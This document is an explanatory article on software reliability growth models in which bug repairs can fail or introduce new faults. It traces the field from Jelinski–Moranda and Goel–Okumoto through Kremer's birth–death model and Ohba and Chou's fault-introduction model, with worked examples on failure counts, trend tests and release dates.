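# Software reliability models in which repairs add new faults

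## Faults, failures and the assumption of perfect repair

Software reliability growth models are statistical models of how failures become less frequent as developers test and repair a program. Engineers fit such a model to past failures and use it to estimate how many faults remain and how often the program will fail. The earliest models, from the 1970s, assumed that every repair removed one fault and added none. Later researchers developed imperfect-debugging models, in which a repair can leave the fault in place or add a new one, so the number of faults can grow during debugging.

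### Faults, failures and repairs

A fault is a defect in a program that can cause failures. A failure is an observed departure from correct behaviour. Suppose a billing program divides a charge by the number of days in the billing period, and nothing stops that number from being zero. This fault may go unnoticed for years, because the program crashes only when a customer opens and closes an account on the same day. Each crash is a failure, and the same fault will cause another each time this happens until someone corrects the code.

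A repair is a change that programmers make to the code after a failure to fix the fault they think caused it. They may have identified the wrong fault. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook on software reliability engineering, Lyu notes that the fault behind a failure sometimes remains a hypothesis that nobody can properly verify, as with timing problems in distributed systems.

Software failures can be treated as random even though software does not wear out. Farr (1983), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation*, traced the randomness to the inputs. A large program can receive so many combinations of inputs that, in ordinary use, the ones that trigger a fault turn up as if at random. Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, calls the inputs on which a given fault produces a failure its "fail set". How often the fault causes trouble depends on the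 size of its fail set and on how often users supply those inputs. A failure rate therefore depends on both the program and how it is used, so it can change when users change their habits, even if the code stays the same.

When repairs go well, failures become rarer. A sample record in Lyu's handbook chapter has 11 failures in the first 24 hours of testing, 10 in the next 24 and 3 in the last 24. A growth model fits a curve to counts like these and extends it. Managers use the extended curve to estimate how much more testing the program needs to reach a target and how reliable it will be when testing stops. *Software Reliability Growth Models* (Wood, 1996) describes using system test data at the computer maker Tandem to predict how many defects remained and so judge whether a product was ready to ship.

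### The failure count as a Poisson process

Many growth models treat the running count of failures, N(t), as a nonhomogeneous Poisson process (NHPP). In an NHPP, events occur randomly, one at a time, at a rate that is a fixed function of time and does not depend on past events. A week with many failures therefore does not change the number expected the following week.

Two functions describe the process. The mean value function m(t) is the expected number of failures by time t. Its slope is the failure intensity, the expected number of failures per unit of time. Given m(t), the probability of seeing exactly n failures by time t is

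P(N(t) = n) = m(t)ⁿ e^(−m(t)) / n!

For a later stretch of time, from t to t + x, the same formula holds with m(t + x) − m(t) in place of m(t). Setting n to zero gives the chance that the program runs through that stretch without failing, which Yamada, in *Software Reliability Modeling Research and Its Brief History in My Career*, and others in the field call the software reliability:

R = e^(−[m(t + x) − m(t)])

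Everything then turns on the choice of m(t), and this is where assumptions about repair come in.

### From Jelinski and Moranda to Goel and Okumoto

Jelinski and Moranda published one of the first growth models in 1972. According to Farr, they had built it at McDonnell Douglas Astronautics for a Navy command system and for parts of the Apollo software. Their model assumes that the program starts with a fixed number of faults, N, and that each remaining fault causes a failure at the same constant rate, φ. The program's initial failure rate is therefore Nφ, and each repair lowers that rate by φ. With 100 faults and a rate of 0.05 per day for each, the first failure occurs after a fifth of a day on average, and the last occurs an average of 20 days after the previous repair.

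Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, turned to the NHPP, and their model amounts to a smooth version of the staircase. Let a be the expected number of faults at the start and b the detection rate, the rate at which each remaining fault causes a failure. By time t the team has seen m(t) failures on average. If each failure led to the removal of one fault, a − m(t) faults remain, and together they produce failures at the rate

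dm/dt = b(a − m), with m(0) = 0.

Write r for the remaining faults, a − m. Then dr/dt = −br, so r shrinks exponentially from its starting value: r = ae^(−bt). Hence

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)),

and the failure intensity is abe^(−bt).

Take a = 100 and b = 0.05 per day, the same figures as before.

| Day | Expected failures so far | Expected faults remaining | Failures per day | Chance of a failure-free next day |
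|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 5.0 | 0.8% |
| 20 | 63.2 | 36.8 | 1.84 | 17% |
| 100 | 99.3 | 0.7 | 0.03 | 97% |

The last column comes from the formula for R. The model predicts an average of 1.79 failures between day 20 and day 21, which gives R = e^(−1.79), or about 0.17. The predicted failure counts are averages, and real counts would vary around them. A Poisson count with mean 63 has a standard deviation of about 8, so anything from 47 to 79 failures by day 20 would be unremarkable.

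Lyu regards the two models as indistinguishable for practical purposes, but they differ in how the number of faults found affects the number expected to remain. Suppose testers have found 70 faults by day 20 instead of the expected 63. In Jelinski and Moranda's model, the initial number of faults is fixed at 100, so exactly 30 remain. In Goel and Okumoto's model, the initial number is random, with mean a, and the expected remainder is still 36.8 however many failures have occurred.

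A manager can turn the curve into a release date. Farr reports two rules that Okumoto and Goel worked out. One is to test until the program reaches a required reliability; in the example, a 95% chance of a failure-free day takes 91 days of testing. The other goes by cost. It pays to continue as long as the failures that another day of testing is likely to expose would cost more to deal with in use than that day costs:

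abe^(−bT) × (cost of a repair in use − cost of a repair in testing) = cost of a day's testing

Here T is the day to stop testing. If a repair in use costs ten units more than a repair in testing, and a day of testing costs one unit, T is about 78 days.

All of this requires good estimates of a and b, and the initial number of faults is hard to estimate. In *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, Littlewood and Sofer examined the usual method, maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. On one of the real failure records collected by John Musa of Bell Laboratories, the estimate of N, the initial number of faults, equalled the number already found from the 25th failure onwards. The fitted model therefore implied that no faults remained, although the program kept failing. The predictions were too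 optimistic on nearly every data set that Littlewood and Sofer tried.

The estimate can also be infinite. This happens when the gaps between failures show no tendency to lengthen, and on another of Musa's systems the estimate stayed infinite for the first 150 failures. Littlewood and Sofer point out that data simulated from the Jelinski–Moranda model, which assumes every repair is perfect, sometimes show no reliability growth either, so such a record need not mean that repairs were doing as much harm as good. They attribute much of the problem to the estimation method, and their Bayesian version, which starts from a prior distribution over the parameters, predicted better on all the records they compared. They also concede that no estimation method will fix the predictions if the assumptions about the program are wrong.

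### Finite-failure and infinite-failure models

As t grows, e^(−bt) goes to zero, so Goel and Okumoto's m(t) levels off at a. A model is a finite-failure model if its m(t) approaches a finite number, and an infinite-failure model if m(t) grows without limit. Musa and Okumoto made this distinction one of the main divisions in their 1983 classification, which Lyu follows.

Whether a model is finite-failure or infinite-failure depends on the total area under its intensity curve, so a model whose intensity falls to zero can belong to either class. Suppose the intensity is 5/(1 + t) failures per day, which starts at 5, as in the example above, and falls towards zero. Then m(t) is 5 ln(1 + t), which grows without limit. It reaches 23 by day 100, 46 by day 10,000 and 100 after more than a million years. The logarithmic model that Musa and Okumoto published in 1984 has this shape. The two classes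 are defined by a limit that no test team will observe, and over the length of a real project a finite-failure curve and an infinite-failure curve can lie close together.

The classification is also based on the total number of failures, not faults. In Goel and Okumoto's model the two totals are equal, so it is easy to conclude that finitely many faults means finitely many failures, but they are equal only because the model assumes perfect repair.

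### Perfect repair and two ways it breaks down

The perfect-repair assumption is that after each failure the team immediately removes the fault that caused it, without adding another. The first step of the derivation above used this assumption. The expression a − m(t) can represent the number of faults remaining only if every failure leads to the removal of exactly one fault. Without the assumption, neither the estimate of remaining faults nor the release dates have a basis.

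Few people who worked with these models believed that faults are repaired immediately and perfectly. Farr found it hard to imagine anyone achieving perfect correction, and Gokhale, Lyu and Trivedi called instantaneous and perfect removal impractical in *Analysis of Software Fault Removal Policies* (2004). Immediate repair is the easier assumption to relax. An analyst can exclude repeat failures from a fault that the team has found but not yet fixed, as Farr suggested, or model the waiting faults as a queue, as Gokhale and colleagues did. A slow repair that works still removes one fault and adds none. Imperfect debugging concerns repairs that fail to remove the fault or that add new ones.

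A repair may leave the fault in place. Yamada gives typing errors in the correction and mistaken analysis of test results as causes. In the billing program, a programmer might guard against a zero in the code that prints invoices but overlook the same calculation in the code that sends reminders. Models usually give each repair a removal probability p, the chance that it removes its intended fault. In these models the number of faults never rises, but it falls more slowly than one per failure because the same fault can cause another failure.

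A repair may also add a fault. The programmer might fix the crash by replacing zero days with one, but the program would then charge same-day customers for a day they do not owe. Modellers represent this with an introduction rate α, the expected number of new faults per repair. They also replace the constant a with a fault content a(t), which counts the initial faults plus all those added by time t. Between 1978 and 1990, several researchers treated such harmful repair as a random process in its own right.

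In one project, some repairs can fail to remove a fault and some can add new ones. Suppose a program has 100 faults, and ten failures lead to ten repairs. Perfect repair leaves 90 faults. If each repair removes a fault with probability p = 0.8 and adds an average of α = 0.3 new faults, the ten repairs remove eight faults on average and add three, which leaves 95, though the log shows ten failures in both cases. The expected net removal per repair is p − α, here 0.5.

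The two defects in repair have different long-run consequences. Under perfect repair, a program with 100 faults cannot fail more than 100 times. If each repair removes the fault with probability p and never adds one, each fault needs 1/p repairs on average. With p at 0.8, the 100 faults produce about 125 failures, and then the failures stop. If repairs can add faults, each new fault can cause a failure, which calls for a repair, which may add another fault. This raises the question of whether a program that starts with finitely many faults can go on failing for ever.

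## 1978 to 1990: harmful repair as a random process

Whether a finite number of faults can produce endless failures depends on how many faults an average repair removes and adds. Researchers first compared the two using equations that left out chance. In *Effect of Manpower Deployment and Bug Generation on Software Error Models*, Shooman and Natarajan (1977) set the change in the number of faults equal to the number that repairs add minus the number they remove. Program managers had told them that all debugging creates some new faults.

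If repairs add faults more slowly than they remove them, the number of faults falls. If the two rates are equal it stays level, and if repairs add faults faster it grows, which Shooman and Natarajan called a "diverging process". In their simplest equations, a constant rate of correction eventually gave a negative number of faults. They also tried making the number of added faults depend on how many were already there, since a change to the code can interact with existing faults. If each repair removes one fault and adds 0.005 for every fault in the program, a program with 200 faults stays at 200. One that starts with more keeps gaining faults, and one that starts with fewer loses them until the equation again gives a negative number.

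Shooman and Natarajan then developed a version in which the size of the staff limits corrections at first and the number of remaining faults limits them later. All these equations give a single path for each starting point. On a real project, some repairs go well and others badly, and when only a few faults remain, whether the program ends up with none can depend on chance.

### Goel and Okumoto's Markov model

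In 1978, a year before publishing their Poisson model, Goel and Okumoto modeled the outcome of each repair as random in a report for the Rome Air Development Center, a US Air Force laboratory. *New Failure Rate Model for Iterative Software Development Life Cycle Process* (Sangeeta, Sharma and Bala, 2019) credits them with the first imperfect-debugging model, although Shooman and Natarajan's equations are older.

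The model tracks the number of remaining faults, j. As in Jelinski and Moranda's model, the program fails at a rate proportional to j, written jb. The repair then removes the fault with probability p, leaving j − 1 faults. Otherwise j faults remain. The process is a Markov process because what happens next depends only on the current number of faults, not on how the program reached it.

Successful repairs occur at the rate pjb, so the mean number of remaining faults is Ne^(−pbt), where N is the initial number. The earlier examples used 100 faults and a detection rate of 0.05 per day. With those values and p = 0.8, an average of 44.9 faults remain after 20 days, compared with 36.8 under perfect repair. Removing all the faults takes 130 days on average instead of 104, and the last fault takes 25 of the 130 days.

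A simplified version reached the aviation industry. Prater, Hitt and Eldredge (1986), in *Software Dependability Assessment Methods*, reviewed nine models that they considered applicable to real-time software, with flight control in mind. Only one, a "generalized imperfect debugging model", allowed for corrections that fail, and they reported that it fitted data well. In its simplest form the failure rate after i − 1 failures is

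b[N − p(i − 1)].

This formula replaces the number of faults removed so far, which is random, with its average, p(i − 1). With 100 faults and p = 0.8, the rate reaches zero after exactly 125 failures. In the full Markov model, the total number of failures is random, with a mean of 125 and a standard deviation of 5.6. Prater and colleagues also list among the model's assumptions that a correction may create new errors, but the formula has no separate term for them.

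Yamada describes a related model in which repairs again succeed with probability p and never add a fault. Each success multiplies the failure rate by a constant below one, so the rate keeps falling but never reaches zero, and the program never stops failing. Endless failures in a model can therefore result from the assumed shape of the failure rate alone.

### Musa's fault reduction factor

Musa's *Software Reliability Modeling* (about 1979) accounts for both failed and harmful repairs with a single ratio, the fault reduction factor B, which is the net number of faults removed per failure detected. If 100 failures lead to repairs that remove 80 faults and add 10, B is 0.7. Removing all N faults from a program then takes about N/B failures, or 143 for N = 100.

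Musa wanted to use the factor B for predictions made before testing, when a project has no failure data of its own. B appeared to be constant across similar test or operating environments, so a team could borrow a value from an earlier project. Reliability tools still include it. In the *General Software Model*, part of a reliability tool from the engineering-software company PTC, B defaults to 0.955 and fault density defaults to 6 faults per 1,000 lines of code. With these settings, a program of 100,000 lines would start with 600 faults and have about 628 failures. Anyone who leaves B at its default is assuming that repairs are almost perfect.

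A single ratio cannot distinguish between kinds of bad repair. B is also 0.7 if three repairs in ten leave the fault in place and none adds a new one. The expected number of failures is the same as before, but the uncertainty is smaller. Explaining this difference requires a model with a separate probability for each possible outcome of a repair.

### Kremer's birth–death model

In *Birth-Death and Bug Counting* (1983), Kremer, who like Musa worked at Bell Laboratories, pointed out that many existing models treat the number of faults as a death process, a random count that can only fall. Kremer generalised this to a birth–death process, in which the count can also rise. After each failure, the repair lowers the number of faults by one with probability p, leaves it unchanged with probability q, or raises it by one with probability r, where p + q + r = 1.

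Kremer's p is the probability that a repair reduces the number of faults. This can be lower than the probability that the repair removes its intended fault, because a repair may remove one fault and add another. Suppose a repair removes its intended fault with probability 0.8 and, independently, adds one with probability 0.3. The number of faults then falls with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, rises with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and stays the same with probability 0.38. The average net reduction is 0.56 − 0.06 = 0.5 faults per repair, which equals 0.8 − 0.3, so both descriptions give the same average. The rest of this section uses p in Kremer's sense.

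The mean number of remaining faults follows directly. With j faults the program fails at the rate jb, and each repair lowers the expected number by p − r. If M(t) is the mean number remaining at time t,

dM/dt = −(p − r)bM, with M(0) = N,

and therefore

M(t) = Ne^(−(p−r)bt).

When r = 0, this is Goel and Okumoto's result. The mean shrinks towards zero if p is greater than r, stays constant if they are equal, and grows exponentially if r is greater.

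Kremer also let the failure rate vary with time. A change in b that affects all faults equally changes how quickly failures and repairs occur, but not the outcome of any repair. The total number of failures therefore depends on p, q and r, not on b, as long as people keep using and repairing the program.

### Failures per initial fault

That total can be found by treating each fault as the parent of the faults left in its place after repair. A fault has no children if its repair lowers the number of faults, one if the number stays the same, and two if it rises. A fault that survives its repair counts as a new child.

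In the billing program, replacing zero days with one removes the original fault but adds the overcharge for same-day customers, so the program still has one fault. When a customer complains, the programmer waives the charge for anyone who closes an account on the day it opened. If the waiver code contains a mistake that also affects refunds, and the overcharge persists in the code for reminders, the second repair leaves two faults. All of these faults descend from the original division by zero.

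Every fault in such a family causes exactly one failure, and its repair then replaces it with none, one or two others. Counting failures is therefore the same as counting members of the family. In Kremer's model the faults cause failures independently, so the N initial faults start N separate families, which together form what mathematicians call a branching process.

The average number of faults left after one repair is

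μ = q + 2r = 1 − (p − r).

An initial fault counts as one failure. It leaves μ faults on average, these leave μ² and so on, so the expected number of failures per initial fault is

1 + μ + μ² + μ³ + … = 1/(1 − μ) = 1/(p − r),

as long as p is greater than r. This agrees with Musa's ratio, since B equals p − r.

The variance takes one more step. Let T be the number of failures in one family and X the number of faults left after the first repair. T is then 1 plus the sizes of X new families, each with the same distribution as T. Two things make T vary: the sizes of the new families, and how many of them there are. Hence

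Var(T) = μVar(T) + Var(X)/(p − r)².

X − 1 equals −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities p, q and r, so Var(X) = p + r − (p − r)². Solving for Var(T) gives

Var(T) = [p + r − (p − r)²]/(p − r)³.

For N initial faults, both the mean and the variance are N times as large. The table uses N = 100 and a detection rate of 0.05 per day.

| p, q, r | Expected failures | Standard deviation | Days for the mean number of faults to halve |
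|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 100 | 0 | 14 |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 143 | 7.8 | 20 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 143 | 10.9 | 20 |
| 0.50, 0.05, 0.45 | 2,000 | 871 | 277 |

The two middle rows have the same fault reduction factor, 0.7, and the same mean, 143 failures. The spread is wider where repairs can add faults, because one bad repair can lead to several more failures. In both cases, though, the number of failures is rarely far from the mean.

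In the last row, half of all repairs reduce the number of faults and 45% increase it. Half of the initial faults disappear at the first repair, yet each initial fault causes 20 failures on average, because a few of them start very large families of faults. Even two equally skilled teams with identical programs could easily see totals of 1,200 and 2,800.

Small changes in repair quality matter far more when p − r is close to zero. A fall in p − r from 0.7 to 0.6 raises the expected number of failures by 24, from 143, while a fall from 0.10 to 0.05 raises it by 1,000. The variance rises even faster, because its denominator is the cube of p − r.

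### When repairs add as many faults as they remove

If p equals r, μ is 1, and the series 1 + 1 + 1 + … has no finite sum. The expected number of failures is infinite. It does not follow that any program actually fails for ever. Let s be the probability that one initial fault's family dies out. The first repair may end the family at once, leave one fault whose family must die out, or leave two whose families must both die out:

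s = p + qs + rs².

Because q = 1 − p − r, this equation factors into (s − 1)(rs − p) = 0. Its solutions are 1 and p/r, and the smaller is the probability that a family dies out. If p is at least as large as r, every family is certain to die out. A program can keep failing forever only if r is greater than p.

The case p = r thus combines certain extinction with an infinite expected number of failures. With p = r = 0.45 and the usual 100 initial faults, about 64% of programs have no faults left after 10,000 days. The remaining 36% average about 280 faults each, so the overall mean is still 100. As time passes, the share of programs with faults shrinks, and the average number of faults in those programs grows. The mean failure rate stays at 5 per day, so m(t) is 5t. Because m(t) grows without limit, this is by definition an infinite-failure model, even though every program eventually stops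 failing.

When r is greater than p, a family dies out with probability p/r, and the whole program becomes free of faults with probability (p/r)^N. If p is 0.45 and r is 0.50, the mean number of faults doubles every 277 days. A program that starts with 100 faults then has about one chance in 38,000 of ever becoming free of faults, and one that starts with five has a 59% chance. Whether repair succeeds therefore depends partly on how many faults the program has when such repair begins, even though the average repair does harm in both cases.

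Unlimited growth in the number of defects is also an assumption. *Mathematical modeling of software reliability testing with imperfect debugging* uses the same three outcomes, in which the number of defects falls by one, stays the same or rises by one, and adds a second model with an upper bound on that number. If there is an upper bound and each repair has some chance of removing a defect, a long enough run of good repairs will eventually clear the program. The expected number of failures is then finite, though it can be enormous, even if a repair is more likely to add a defect than to remove one (r > p).

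Other modellers exclude harmful repair regimes from the start. Sangeeta and colleagues use p, q and r in a model of software developed in successive iterations, and they assume that p is greater than r. Their model fitted the data better than five others, including Goel and Okumoto's imperfect-debugging model, in 10 of 12 iterations of the programming tool Eclipse and 7 of 9 iterations of a related Java toolkit. These comparisons cannot show whether p really exceeded r, because the model assumes that it did.

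### A simulation with repairs waiting in a queue

The formulas above also require every repair to follow immediately after the failure. *Incorporating Fault Debugging Activities Into Software Reliability Models* (Gokhale, Lyu and Trivedi, 2006) uses simulation because a birth–death process with realistic failure and repair rates has no closed-form solution. Gokhale, Lyu and Trivedi took p, q and r from Kremer. To study imperfect repair on its own, they left out testing and started with 34 faults awaiting repair and a constant debugging rate of 0.1. As they lowered p and raised r, the expected number of remaining faults rose. Past a certain threshold, the program could end up with more faults than it started with.

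The threshold here is p = r, as in the branching calculation. In Kremer's model, a program with more faults fails more often and so gets more repairs, which makes the mean number of faults change exponentially. But at a constant debugging rate, the number of repairs per unit of time does not depend on the length of the queue, so the mean follows a straight line, 34 − 0.1(p − r)t, until the queue is nearly empty. With p = 0.8 and r = 0.1, about 10 faults remain after 340 units of time and about 34 attempted repairs.

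Delays in repair raise a program's failure rate even if every repair works. In another example from Gokhale and colleagues, an average of 23.16 faults were detected but only 17.64 were repaired. They put the program's actual failure rate at 0.093, 50% higher than the 0.062 implied by immediate repair. They also considered harmful repair a serious problem in practice, citing sources including Levendel's 1990 work on defect data from large systems for the suggestion that repairs introduce most of the faults customers encounter.

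### Why the failures no longer form a Poisson process

In Kremer's model the failure rate is jb, where j, the current number of faults, depends on how all the earlier repairs turned out, whereas in an NHPP the failure rate is a fixed function of time. Each added fault raises the failure rate by b until someone removes it, and the repair that removes it may add another. Two programs with the same initial faults and the same p, q, r and b can therefore have very different failure rates on day 100.

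With perfect repair, failures follow a nonhomogeneous Poisson process (NHPP) if the initial number of faults has a Poisson distribution, as in Goel and Okumoto's 1979 model, and each fault causes one failure at a random time independent of the others. The numbers of failures in separate months are then independent. If repairs can add faults, an initial fault may lead to one failure or to hundreds, spread over months. A fault that leads to many failures in one month tends to lead to many in the next, so the monthly numbers are no longer independent.

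The number of earlier failures therefore helps predict the number of later ones, which is impossible in an NHPP. For the program with p = 0.50 and r = 0.45, again with 100 initial faults and a detection rate of 0.05 per day, a higher failure count than expected is a sign from about the third day that more faults remain than expected. With p = 0.8 and r = 0.1, a higher count is a sign that fewer faults remain than expected for about the first seven weeks, because most failures at that stage lead to the removal of an original fault. After that, a higher count is a sign that more faults remain.

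How much this matters depends on how close r is to p. A Poisson count with a mean of 143 has a standard deviation of 12, close to the 10.9 in the milder example. With a mean of 2,000, the Poisson standard deviation is 45, while Kremer's model gives 871. An analyst using the Poisson formula would expect between about 1,910 and 2,090 failures, and most such programs would fall outside that range. Ohba and Chou nevertheless kept the Poisson process in their 1989 equation for added faults and modeled only the average effect of repair.

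## 1989: Ohba and Chou's model of faults added by repairs

In *Does Imperfect Debugging Affect Software Reliability Growth?*, a 1989 paper from IBM Japan, Ohba and Chou asked whether the standard growth models still work for programs whose repairs add faults. Huang, Kuo and Lyu (2007), in *An Assessment of Testing-Effort Dependent Software Reliability Growth Models*, report that Ohba and Chou found that about 14% of the faults developers removed during an observation period led to new faults, and that the growth models still applied, but with different parameter values. If each of those repairs added one fault, the introduction rate α was 0.14.

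### The equation and its solution

The model keeps Goel and Okumoto's 1979 assumptions, except that each repair also adds α new faults on average.

By time t the programmers have made an average of m(t) repairs, so the fault content is

a(t) = a + αm(t).

They have also removed m(t) faults. The number remaining is therefore

a(t) − m(t) = a − (1 − α)m(t),

and failures occur at b times that number:

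dm/dt = b[a − (1 − α)m], with m(0) = 0.

Write r for the remaining faults, as before. Each failure now lowers r by 1 − α instead of 1, so dr/dt = −(1 − α)br, and r = ae^(−(1−α)bt). Putting this into r = a − (1 − α)m and solving for m gives

m(t) = [a/(1 − α)] × (1 − e^(−(1−α)bt)).

Goel and Okumoto's curve was a(1 − e^(−bt)). The new curve has the same shape, but it levels off at a/(1 − α) instead of a, and approaches that plateau at the rate (1 − α)b instead of b. The plateau matches the result from Kremer's model, in which the average number of failures per initial fault is 1 divided by the net number of faults removed per repair. The product of the plateau and the rate is still ab, so the failure rate starts at the same value, but it then declines more slowly because of the added faults.

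With the usual 100 faults and detection rate of 0.05 per day, an α of 0.14 raises the plateau to 116 failures and lowers the rate to 0.043 per day. By day 20 the expected number of failures is 67, compared with 63 under perfect repair. This difference is half the standard deviation of the count, too small to notice in a single project.

This explains why the growth models still apply. An engineer who knows nothing about added faults can fit Goel and Okumoto's curve to the failures and forecast later failures correctly. But the engineer will mistake the plateau for the initial number of faults, when it also includes every fault that repairs will ever add. Suppose α is 0.5. By day 100 the program has had 184 failures on average and will eventually have 200. The engineer concludes that 16 faults remain, but the program contains only 8, and later repairs will add the other 8.

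The estimated initial number of faults can depend heavily on whether the model allows for added faults. In *Hyper-Geometric Distribution Software Reliability Growth Model with Imperfect Debugging*, Hou, Kuo and Chang fitted a related model to a record of 460 faults and estimated an initial number of 367, which means that repairs added at least 93. The same model without added faults gave an estimate of 546. Hou and colleagues also objected to a constant introduction rate, because programmers get better at repair with practice, and let the rate fall during testing.

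### The same curve from repairs that fail but add nothing

In 1990 Kapur and Garg published a Poisson counterpart of Goel and Okumoto's Markov model, in which each repair removes its fault with probability p and never adds one. The expected number of faults removed is again a(1 − e^(−pbt)), and each removal takes 1/p failures on average, so

m(t) = (a/p) × (1 − e^(−pbt)).

Kapur and Garg's formula becomes Ohba and Chou's when p is replaced with 1 − α. Kapur, Gupta and colleagues (2008) point out in *Effect of Introduction of Fault and Imperfect Debugging on Release Time* that the two models are mathematically equivalent but rest on different assumptions. Hou and colleagues cite Kapur and Garg for the formula but describe its parameter as a fault introduction rate, which is Ohba and Chou's interpretation.

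The average number of remaining faults is also the same in both models at every moment, but the models differ in how many distinct faults the program ever has. With p = 0.5 and no added faults, 100 faults cause 200 failures, an average of two each. With α = 0.5 and no failed repairs, 200 faults cause one failure each. In the billing program, the first case would look like the division by zero turning up again, and the second like the new overcharge. A team can't tell the two cases apart by only counting failures, but it can if it traces each failure to its fault and checks when that fault entered the code.

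Kapur and colleagues combined the two defects in one model, in which only a successful removal can add a fault. The expected number of failures then levels off at a/[p(1 − α)]. They fitted the model to 136 failures of a command and control system and obtained p = 0.998 and α = 0.013. But the data can determine only the curve's plateau and rate, so other combinations of a, b, p and α fit exactly as well. Huang and colleagues estimated that repairs in another project added about one fault per 100 removed, but their estimate also came from a fitted curve and has the same problem.

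The equivalence between failed and harmful repairs has a limit. In Kapur and Garg's model, repairs at worst fix nothing, so that p is zero and the program keeps failing at its initial rate, whereas in Ohba and Chou's model repairs can make the program worse.

### When each repair adds about one fault

For any α below 1, the curve levels off. If α equals 1, the average number of remaining faults stays at a, as it did in Kremer's model when p equalled r, and m(t) is the straight line abt. If α is above 1, failures grow exponentially:

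m(t) = [a/(α − 1)] × (e^((α−1)bt) − 1).

A program with 100 faults can therefore have an infinite expected number of failures, although an individual program may still run out of faults by chance. Hou and colleagues restrict the introduction rate to values below 1, which rules out endless failures before any data are examined.

The table shows what happens in 100 days of testing, again with 100 initial faults and a detection rate of 0.05 per day.

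| α | Expected failures by day 100 | Plateau | Faults remaining on day 100 | Failures per day on day 100 | (1 − α)bT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 100 | 0.7 | 0.03 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 184 | 200 | 8 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 393 | 1,000 | 61 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 488 | 10,000 | 95 | 4.8 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 500 | none | 100 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 649 | none | 165 | 8.2 | −0.5 |

In the long run, the program with α = 0.99 will have 10,000 failures on average, and the program with α = 1 will keep failing without limit. After 100 days, though, their expected counts differ by only 12, which is less than the standard deviation of 22 for a Poisson count of about 500. Raising α to 1.01 makes the failures grow exponentially, but the expected count at 100 days is still only 513, so no one could reliably tell the three programs apart from their failure counts at that point.

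### How long a test must run

The last column of the table explains why. Let T be the length of the test and write x for (1 − α)bT. The expected number of failures during the test can then be written as

m(T) = abT × (1 − e^(−x))/x.

When x is small, the second factor is close to 1 − x/2. With x = 0.05, the curve ends 2.5% below the straight line abT. When x is well below 1, a test of length T cannot show whether a program has a finite number of failures ahead of it or will keep failing for ever.

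In practice, testers do not know a or b, so they cannot compare the 488 failures with the 500 that the straight line would reach. They have to look for a slowdown within the record itself. With α at 0.99, the expected counts are 247 failures in the first 50 days and 241 in the last 50. The difference between these counts has a standard deviation of 22, so the second half will often have more failures than the first.

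Before fitting their models, Huang and colleagues ran the Laplace test, a standard check for whether failures are slowing down. It compares the average failure time with the midpoint of a testing period of length T. If the failure rate is constant, the average should fall near T/2, with a standard deviation of T/√(12n) for n failures. The Laplace factor is the distance of the average from the midpoint, measured in these standard deviations. It is negative when the average falls before the midpoint, which means that failures have become rarer. Huang and colleagues treat values between −2 and 2 as showing no clear change.

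A small slowdown moves the average failure time forward by about xT/12. Dividing by the standard deviation gives an expected Laplace factor of about

−x√(n/12).

For α = 0.99 in the table, the expected factor is −0.3, far too small to notice. For α = 0.9 it is −2.8, which testers would usually notice. The x needed for an expected factor of −2 depends on the number of failures, n. It is about 7/√n, which is 0.3 with 500 failures but only 0.03 with 50,000. These figures assume Poisson variation. Added faults make the counts vary more, so x actually has to be larger.

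The same calculation gives the length of test at which the expected factor reaches −2. This takes about 18 days under perfect repair, about 78 days with α at 0.9, and about 350 days with α at 0.99, by which time the testers have seen some 1,600 failures. Even then, the chance of a clear result is only about 50%. A short test of a perfectly repaired program can therefore look like a long test of a program whose repairs add nearly as many faults as they remove.

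Real failure records can go a long time without a clear trend. Huang and colleagues examined one from a database program of about 1.3 million lines, from which testers removed 328 faults in 19 weeks. The Laplace factor stayed between −2 and 2 for roughly the first 14 weeks, so until then there was no good evidence that the failures would ever end. After that, it showed that failures were becoming rarer. The early lack of a trend does not mean that repairs were adding faults, because teams often test harder as a project goes on, which brings more failures per week and can hide an improvement in the program. In a second record, from Tandem, the factor was negative throughout, although testers found only 100 faults.

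### What added faults do to release dates

If repairs add faults, a manager has to wait longer for the failure rate to fall. The rate falls as e^(−(1−α)bt), so the time needed to reach a given rate is proportional to 1/(1 − α). The next table applies the two release rules described earlier (a 95% chance of a failure-free day, and the lowest cost), with the same costs as before.

| α | Release day for 95% reliability | Release day by cost | Chance of a failure-free day if released on day 91 |
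|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | 78 | 95% |
| 0.14 | 106 | 91 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 183 | 156 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 915 | 782 | 4% |

If α is 1 or more, the program never reaches the target. When α is exactly 1, an extra month of testing does not change how many failures users have per day.

Gokhale and colleagues warn that models with instant and perfect repair tend to give optimistic estimates of remaining faults and release times. In Ohba and Chou's model, the release date is optimistic if the manager takes a and b from an earlier project and assumes perfect repair, since that manager will release the program on day 91 whatever α is. A manager who instead fits the curve to the current project's failures will choose the right day on average, because the fitted plateau and rate already include the effect of α, but will overestimate the number of faults still in the program.

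Even a small α matters by the time of release. With α at 0.14, the program has 15% more faults on day 20 than it would under perfect repair, and 89% more on day 91. Huang and colleagues cite Yin and colleagues, who similarly suggested that modellers could ignore added faults while many faults remained but should allow for them once the product was mature.

When x is very small, fitting the curve no longer gives a usable date. After 100 days, a program with α at 0.99 and one with α at 1.01 have nearly the same record, but only the first will ever meet the 95% target, after about 25 years of testing. The manager does not need to know which program this is, because both still fail about five times a day and another 100 days of the same work will hardly change that. Making better repairs would help far more. If the team could bring α down to 0.5, the failure rate would halve every four weeks.

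### Paying for better repairs

Xie and Yang (2003), in *A study of the effect of imperfect debugging on software development cost*, included the cost of better repairs in the decision about when to release software. They treated the probability of perfect debugging, p, as a "testing level" that managers can raise to some extent by spending more, and looked for the level that minimises total cost. In the model, which Kapur and colleagues describe in detail, testing costs C/(1 − p) per unit of time, where C is a basic cost. This cost rises without limit as p approaches 1, so no budget is large enough for perfect repair.

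In Kapur and colleagues' example, the program starts with about 142 faults and has a detection rate of 0.125. A repair costs $200 during testing and $1,500 after release, and the basic cost of testing is $10 per unit of time. They report Xie and Yang's best policy as p = 0.85, with release after 55.2 units of time.

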